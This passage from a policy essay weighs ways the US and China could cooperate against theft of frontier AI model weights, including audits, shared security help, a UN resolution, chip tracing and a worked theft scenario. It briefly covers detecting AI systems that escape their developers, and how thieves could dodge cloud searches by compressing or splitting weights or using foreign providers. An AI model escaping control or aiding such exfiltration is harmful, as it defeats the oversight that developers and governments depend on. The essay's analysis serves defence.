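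Each government could ask its own auditors to check its labs and tell the other government only whether the labs had passed. Bucknall and colleagues point to a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much a flight could reveal. Audits could similarly be limited to agreed questions. They will soon be more common in the United States because an Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. A post from China's state broadcaster demanded such audits of American companies before Washington asked China to restrict its own models.

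Each government may not accept auditors who answer to the other, and standards can also serve commercial aims. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese companies have used international telecommunications standards against foreign competitors in China, though they call such misuse the exception. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China would welcome exchanges on incidents and testing, but not rules that the United States had defined alone. Chinese engineers would therefore need to help write any joint standard from the start.

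### Direct help with security

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code, with the Soviet Union. Drawing on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer*, Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw a benefit in preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away secrets about the weapons.

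The United States considered similar help for China and Pakistan, but it proved harder. According to RAND, the lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. American officials also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The technology therefore has to be simple enough to explain, the experts have to know one another, and the help must not encourage the recipient to take new risks.

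Encryption that ties weights to particular chips would work rather like a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, because a thief who copied the file would also need the key. Engineers could explain the general method to a rival with little risk, since it is public, but details of how a lab stores its keys would show a spy where to look. Washington might also find it awkward to recommend a method that works best on the advanced chips whose export it restricts.

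Rivals could train security engineers together more easily than they could open their labs to each other. The nuclear security centre in Beijing let Chinese and American specialists work together at a site without nuclear weapons. A similar centre for AI could put an open-weight model on servers arranged like those of a frontier lab, and engineers from both countries could practise attacking and defending it without seeing each other's real labs. The engineers would learn some of each other's hacking methods, though, so both governments would probably prefer to send people from private security companies.

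The Beijing centre also shows that such work can continue on a smaller scale. Rivalry has derailed official cooperation there, but NTI and two Chinese organisations still hosted a meeting of experts in the building in July (NTI, 2026). *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, including on security against terrorists, and built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists. Unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and Western countries are newer. Kimmel cites a count of 12, but the people who guard model weights at the labs may not take part in any of them.

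### A duty on every state

A gang can steal a model in one country, rent chips in a second and live in a third. A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to punish non-state actors who copy weights without authorisation, make its developers guard dangerous models, and have cloud companies verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run one. Banks already run similar checks on new customers.

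In the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng explains why this approach appeals to some Chinese scholars. Rules against the spread of nuclear weapons made governments responsible for the companies and individuals within their borders, which indirectly kept weapons from terrorists. Zheng wants the United Nations to spell out states' responsibilities for preventing the misuse and spread of AI, and thinks a deal between Washington and Beijing would not be enough. But he doubts that the nuclear rules can be applied directly to AI, because it is much more widely available than uranium.

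Governments would reveal almost nothing to rivals under the resolution, because each would write its own laws and report on them. Outsiders could read those laws but would struggle to tell whether anybody enforced them. Poorer countries might need help, as Qi Haotian stresses, because many lack the means to police AI. The Resolution 1540 committee already arranges similar help.

Trump's refusal to accept any global mechanism for controlling AI is an obstacle because the United States can veto a resolution. His government might more easily accept a narrower text that left enforcement to each country. The drafters would also have to define stolen weights carefully. It is legal to own a file that a developer has published, but it would be illegal to own an identical file that a thief has posted online, and many people might download the thief's copy without knowing the difference. China would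 probably insist that the definition exclude distillation.

### Tracing the chips and protecting the targets

After a theft, investigators could look for the computing power the thieves were using. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to find AI systems that have escaped their developers, concludes that traces in networks and computing infrastructure are the most promising evidence for investigators with access to the right data. Escaped systems and thieves would both need a lot of chips and leave records of network traffic and payments. Cryptocurrency can make the payer harder to identify, but Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States and China have agreed to cooperate against money laundering through it.

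Cloud companies hold most of the evidence, and they may not want to reveal their customers to a foreign government. They could search their own records and report only the few accounts that look suspicious. A rival could not tell whether a company had searched properly, but if the stolen copy later turned up on the company's servers, the company would have to explain why it had missed it.

The other part of a joint response is to fix the software that the stolen model could attack. This is close to one of the two subjects that Kimmel's former officials thought workable. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic let some organisations use Mythos to repair their systems, but none were Chinese, and that it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. If a gang stole a model like Mythos, Chinese banks would be among the least prepared targets.

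The United States could help China fix vulnerable software without sharing the model. American engineers could use it to find flaws in widely used open-source programs and report them to the volunteers and companies that maintain those programs, who would then publish fixes for everyone. Beijing would learn about the flaws when everybody else did. Military hackers in both countries would lose some weaknesses they had hoped to exploit, so their commanders might resist. Flaws in software that only Chinese banks use would be harder to handle, because reporting them would show that Americans had been examining that software.

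Governments could also rehearse their response to a theft together. Gekker and colleagues' panel ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness. Members of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism practised responding to attacks together even after Russia annexed Crimea.

Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees the Hugging Face break-in as an example of why cooperation is valuable after an AI failure, because a Chinese open model helped contain the break-in. But Hugging Face's staff downloaded the model and ran it themselves. The case shows that defenders can use a rival country's technology, which is much easier than getting help from its officials.

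### The first days after a theft

Suppose that on a Saturday night a criminal group copies an American company's unreleased model, which has 2 trillion weights and is very good at finding flaws in banking software. Copying it takes 4.4 hours over a fast connection. The company discovers the theft on Tuesday.

A shared security standard could have changed the outcome. If the company had limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the thieves would have had about 324 gigabytes by Tuesday, or 16 percent of the file. A model cannot run on a sixth of its weights, so the company could have cut the connection then and left the group with nothing usable. If the weights had also been encrypted, even a complete copy would have been useless without the key. Sharing information about the group might have helped even earlier. If a Chinese lab had reported in August that the same people had tried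 to bribe one of its engineers, the American company could have warned its own staff.

If these defences fail, the warning matters most. Suppose an American company discovers on Tuesday that criminals have copied a model that is unusually good at attacking banks. Without an agreement, the company would call its lawyers and the FBI, but nobody would tell the Chinese government. With an agreement, the Chinese government would receive a short notice of the theft and the threat to banks that evening, and its regulators would tell banks to install pending updates and watch for intruders. If an attack hit a bank in Shanghai on Friday, Chinese officials would already have a reason to suspect criminals rather than the American government.

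On Wednesday, cloud companies in both countries search for the group. Suppose 50,000 customers rent enough chips to run the model, and a general search for odd behaviour wrongly flags one honest customer in a hundred. The companies would have 500 innocent customers to investigate. If the victim supplies the time of the theft and the size of the file, the companies can drop everyone who has not loaded a file of about that size since Saturday. If one in 50 of the flagged customers has loaded such a file, ten remain, and staff could check them in an afternoon. Some may be running Kimi K3, and the companies could rule them out by comparing their files with the published Kimi K3 file.

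The group could avoid this search by compressing the weights, splitting the file or using a cloud company in another country. If it compressed the weights, the search would have to cover a wider range of file sizes, and more innocent customers would need checking. A duty on every state to require identity checks would help with the foreign cloud company, which would already have verified the customer. But a resolution passed on Wednesday would not help by Friday, because countries need to have put their laws in place years earlier. Direct help with security also takes time, although a better-trained team might have noticed the theft on Sunday.

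Meanwhile, the company can use its own copy of the model to look for flaws. If it uses 3,200 chips and the group has 32, it can search as much software in a day as the group can in 100 days. Its copy is also already running, while the group must first adapt software to an unfamiliar model. But the defenders' advantage is less than 100 to 1, because they have to protect thousands of programs and the attackers need only one good flaw. Banks also have to install the fixes, which may take weeks.

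The group might decide on Friday that the police are too close and post the model online. Tracing the group's chips would then matter much less, because anybody could download the model. The warning and the software fixes would still help, and the two countries would have had three days to prepare before the model became public.
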